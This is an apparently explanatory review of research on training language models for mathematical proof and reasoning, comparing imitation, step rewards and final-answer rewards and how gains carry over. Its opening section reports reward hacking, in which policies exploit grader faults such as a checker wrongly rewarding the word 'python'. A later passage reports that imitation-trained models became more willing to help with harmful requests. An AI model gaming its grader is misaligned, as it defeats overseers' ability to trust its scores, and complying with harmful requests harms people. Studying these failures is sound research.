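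A grader's errors are dangerous when a prover can find and repeat them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. An equivalent in proof writing might be a phrase such as "by a standard argument" that reliably makes the grader overlook a gap.

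*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found the same distinction in a task with rules written as code, so an exact program could score every output during training. A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited graders that were too lenient about what counted as sufficient. Faults that preserved the ranking of outputs did little harm, and a language-model judge was among the harmless graders, but its task was much narrower than grading olympiad proofs.

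A better grader can delay the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with a weak and a strong grader, and compared the graders' verdicts with those of a panel of other models. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained with the strong grader improved until the end of training. The panel still rejected some of the credit that the strong grader newly awarded.

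When training the prover SU-01, Li and colleagues replaced malformed or highly repetitive solutions before the grader saw them, so that the model couldn't earn rewards by confusing the grader. An experienced evaluator who read some of QED-Nano's proofs found no clear sign of gaming, though Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the benchmarks, was occasionally a little generous. The comparison did not cover the smaller model that had supplied the training rewards.

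DeepSeek's retraining method can keep up with the prover only while extra computation still exposes the prover's mistakes. The expert marks show that this worked well enough to produce excellent proofs. But the experts marked proofs from the finished systems, and the competition proofs had already been selected through a long search. Their marks therefore don't show how many flawed proofs earned rewards during training, or whether their share was rising by the end.

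## Which training carries over to unfamiliar or longer problems?

All of these training methods can improve a model on new problems of the kind it practised. RLVR nearly tripled the share of unseen competition problems that Yue and colleagues' model solved in one attempt. Gains carry over less easily to longer problems, other subjects and tasks outside mathematics, and the evidence differs for each. Training a model to write out proofs can make it worse at longer problems. Final-answer rewards have usually preserved a model's other abilities better than trace imitation has, but imitation does much better with varied traces and enough training. Researchers have hardly tested how well training with step rewards carries over.

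### Longer proofs

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a dataset called PITA to test whether traces help with longer problems. It contains over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "implies". Models must judge whether each statement is true or false. One group of models learned to write a Lean proof before giving the verdict, and the other learned to give the verdict immediately. For a false statement, the trace shows a search that tries each option and backtracks until no options are left.

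The researchers trained both groups on statements with proofs up to the median length, then tested them on statements with longer proofs. They repeated this for four families of statements, which differ in depth (the number of distinct proof states needed to reach a verdict) and breadth (the number of different statements of a given size). The table gives average accuracy on the statements with longer proofs. The models had 32 billion parameters, except in the last row, where they had 7 billion.

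| Family | Shape | Verdict at once | Proof first | Proofs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| Only "implies" | Broad, fairly shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Is p in this list? | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Must two pigeons share a hole? | Narrow, deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Writing a proof helped on the two broad problem families and hurt on the two narrow ones. On the pigeonhole problems, it lowered scores by 47 points in these averages, and Tong and colleagues report a drop of as much as 50 in their summary. Both groups of models did well on new statements when the proofs were of lengths they had trained on, so the difficulty came from the extra length. The same pattern appeared in three model families.

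Two details of the data affect how the gaps should be interpreted. In the "implies" family, 99% of the training statements were true but 86% of the test statements were false, so a model that learned to answer "true" by default would do badly. Giving true and false statements equal weight shrinks the 42-point advantage of proofs to between 7 and 11 points. The 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from only 36 sets of conditions, each written with every possible arrangement of brackets. If the same conditions appear with both short and long proofs, a direct model could do well by recognising them.

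### Proofs that never end

The largest source of failure on pigeonhole problems was the 32,000-token limit, which about half of the proofs hit before reaching a verdict. These count as wrong. Of the finished proofs, roughly 72% reached the right verdict. If the unfinished ones had done as well, the gap would have shrunk from 47 points to about 11, but the unfinished problems were probably harder.

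A right verdict didn't guarantee a sound trace. Tong and colleagues used Lean to replay 100 traces per problem family from 7-billion-parameter models. In the "implies" family, only 39% of the traces with right verdicts were correct throughout. On pigeonhole problems, the model labeled 15 statements true but produced no valid proof of any of them.

The models that wrote proofs had also seen far more training text, which could explain their advantage on broad problems. To check, the researchers took models that had already learned from proofs and continued training them in two ways, with about the same number of tokens. The models that went back to answering immediately had a median accuracy of 69% on the family of all statements, compared with 82% for those that kept writing proofs. Writing a proof during the test therefore helped even models that had already learned from proofs.

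Both groups learned by imitation, so PITA does not test reinforcement learning. This matters especially for the unfinished proofs, because imitation never penalises a model for failing to finish its own proofs. Under a final-answer reward, an unfinished solution gets no reward, so training would favour solutions that reach a verdict. That might fix much of the failure on pigeonhole problems, or the model might learn to stop early and guess.

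### Why a longer trace can obscure the answer

Tong and colleagues reproduced the same trade-off in a task simple enough to analyse. Symbols form several separate chains, such as A → B → C, and a model must determine whether one symbol leads to another. The direct model answers immediately, while the trace model first lists every symbol in the second symbol's chain. Both models train on pairs that are close together and are tested on pairs further apart.

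With the list, distant pairs are no harder than close ones, because the first symbol appears somewhere in the list if it belongs to the chain, and the order of the input doesn't affect this small model. Its accuracy on distant pairs therefore stayed high regardless of the number of chains. The direct model had no comparable aid, and its accuracy fell roughly with the square of the number of chains.

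Longer chains create a different problem. The model represents each symbol as a list of $H$ random numbers and, in the simplified theory, averages these lists over the $L$ symbols in its input. If the first symbol appears again in the trace, the variance of each number in the average changes from

$$\frac{1}{L}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{L+2}{L^2},$$

which is larger by a factor of $1+2/L$. With ten symbols that is a 20% difference, and with 100 it is only 2%, so the repeated symbol gets harder to detect. The theory implies that a trace model needs about four times the width $H$ to handle chains twice as long, while a direct model needs only twice the width.

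The theory explains the simple task better than PITA. When the language models failed on deep problems, it was mostly because they didn't finish, which can't happen in the simple task because the list has a fixed length. The theory still shows that long traces can be a disadvantage even when every step is correct.

### New rules for a familiar game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning, tested models on changed rules rather than longer problems. One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. With a jack, two aces and a two, (10 + 1 + 1) × 2 works under the old rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as (11 + 1) × 2 × 1. The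 second task was street navigation, where the commands changed from compass directions to "left" and "right".

The researchers first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on each task, then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both. The table shows performance under the new rules. The navigation figures are for individual steps.

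| Task | Starting point | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The harm from imitation is clearer here than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which added only three or four points in the card game. The reinforcement learning setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With only one check, accuracy under the new card rule rose by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten checks using the same amount of computing. So part of what carried over may have been the ability to use feedback.

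Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. Without any fine-tuning first, this model gave rambling answers that the checker couldn't read, and no run improved. After too much fine-tuning, the model was so closely fitted to the old rule that reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the 2025 result, arguing that a model can ignore a rule that is always the same in training. When the instructions varied during imitation, models did well on instructions they hadn't seen. Adding reasoning traces helped them with harder problems, such as larger puzzle grids and five cards instead of four. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes the gap in models that process images to training data, and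 narrows it by filtering the examples.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Changing a card's value is a smaller change than moving from mathematics to programming or writing an email. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks more consistently than the others. Because published models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's correct-answer traces, and the other learned from final-answer rewards.

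| Tests | Base model | Trace imitation | Final-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The 51.0% is the average of the four scores in that group. Huan and colleagues print 60.0%, which doesn't match them.

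Imitation improved other kinds of reasoning overall, though coding got worse. It did worst on ordinary tasks, where the average score fell by more than half. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's word choices much more widely than reinforcement learning did. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model added "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively" as if it were solving a puzzle. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own solutions, so it is less likely to change how the model writes an email.

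Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and teacher and found that imitation transferred much better with longer training. After one pass through 20,000 traces, they saw the same weak transfer. With eight passes, performance on several other tasks first dipped and then rose above the base model's level.

| Training | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
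|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long mathematics traces | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Traces from the Countdown number game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

The Countdown result suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking can carry over, since the game involves little besides arithmetic. Training on lower-quality solutions made the model worse even at mathematics. Weaker models gained little from the good traces and mostly learned to write at length.

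The two studies disagree most sharply on HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements. After imitation, Huan and colleagues' model scored 2.3% and Ren and colleagues' scored 72.8%. Before training, the models had scored 35.7% and 54.7% respectively, so the testing procedures can't have been identical. A score near zero on such a test may mean that the model no longer gives its answer in the expected form, rather than that it has lost the underlying ability.

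Imitation training also had an unwanted effect outside mathematics, which a developer who tests only for improved reasoning would miss. Ren and colleagues found that models trained only on mathematics traces became more willing to help with harmful requests, sometimes justifying this with phrases like "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

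### How many traces, and whose?

Imitation usually sees one correct solution to each problem, while reinforcement learning learns from many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, tested how much this matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with final-answer rewards, which raised its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then tried to match this by imitation:

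1. With one correct trace per problem, about 15,000 in all, imitation matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tests.
2. With as many correct traces as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it nearly caught up.
3. With the 98,000 wrong-answer traces added as well, it drew level.
4. With the same total but 10% of the traces from a stronger model, it pulled ahead.

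Many of the wrong solutions probably contain useful correct steps, which may explain the surprising benefit of adding them. Hou and colleagues also sorted the solutions by method and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used these methods more often on other tasks.

This weakens the claim that models trained by imitation only memorise, but it doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because 90% of the traces in the best mixture came from a copy of the model that had already been trained on final-answer rewards. The result shows that a model can learn by imitation most of what another learned through reinforcement learning, including whatever made those skills carry over to new problems.

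The formatting problem also does not show in the averages. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten choices, a model trained to imitate one trace per problem from the stronger model scored 1.1%, while random guessing would score about 10%. Some of the transfer reported in these studies is therefore the ability to give an answer in a format the scoring program accepts.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

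Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined what final-answer rewards had added to 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All had trained on competition mathematics. Where developers disclosed the reinforcement learning data, physics nearly always made up at most about 1% of it, so physics was close to a new subject for this stage of training.

A model can only score if it finishes within its token limit and then gets the answer right. With $f$ for the share of attempts that finish and $a$ for accuracy among those, the score is $fa$, and a change in it splits into

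$$\Delta(fa)=\underbrace{\Delta f\cdot a_{\text{after}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{before}}\cdot\Delta a}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and is right on half of those, for a score of 30%. Its score could rise to 45% if it finished 90% of its attempts and was still right on half of them, or if it still finished 60% but was right on 75% of those. The first improvement might disappear if the original model were allowed longer outputs.

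Yang also separates out reach, which counts the trained model's successes on problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The original model's successes on problems where the trained model failed in the same way are subtracted. At the token limits used in training, the average gain in physics was about 4.6 points, of which 2.6 came from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

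Reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to reach the answer sooner. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score, which was sometimes a drop, came from whether the models finished within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% at that limit and the original models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80% on those problems.

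Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just five still seemed to show a new ability after further attempts and reading. Some of the apparent gains in reliability were also due to answer format or grading, which accounted for 12 of the differences in a sample of 40 problems where the trained model did better.

The study defines reach strictly, excluding problems that the original model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain. The original models had already learned to write long traces, often by imitating a stronger model. The study therefore measures what final-answer rewards add after imitation, and provides little evidence about what they could teach a model that had not first learned by imitation.

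Final-answer rewards may do more to help a model solve unfamiliar or longer problems when its earlier training covered less. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* trained a tiny model (107 million parameters) on stories in which objects change hands. Pre-training covered chains of one to four events with few distractions. Reinforcement learning then used various mixtures of longer chains, up to ten events, and stories with more distractions. Afterward, the model could solve many problems well outside its pre-training range. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if at least one of 128 attempts had both the right answer and the right trace.

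How well these gains carried over depended on the kind of reasoning. On problems outside the range covered by reinforcement learning, models kept about 50–70% of their gains in tracking events forward, finding rules and drawing analogies, but they became worse than before training at working backwards to a missing event. Results on analogies improved mainly on the first attempt and much less when models had 128 attempts, which suggests that training mainly made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, rather than able to solve new ones.

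This training graded the trace as well as the final answer. A right answer earned 1 with a right trace but only 0.2 with a wrong one, so most of the reward depended on the steps. The study shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's range when its pre-training is narrow, but its results don't show how much of that came from grading the trace.

### The comparison nobody has run

A fair test would train copies of one model on the same problems, using traces, step scores or final-answer rewards, then compare them on longer problems and in other subjects. No large trial like this appears to exist. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), the closest, is a small study that compares imitation, final-answer rewards and a reward that includes the reasoning process. It tests the models on unseen tasks that require working back to an explanation. Final-answer rewards beat imitation on every task with a 4-billion-parameter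 model and on nine of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter one. But the imitated traces were synthetic, and Hou and colleagues' results suggest that more traces, or traces from another source, might have narrowed the gap.

Lightman and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) kept its lead on recent science exams, which is still the best evidence on whether step scores carry over to new subjects. However, the PRM only chose among finished solutions in that test.
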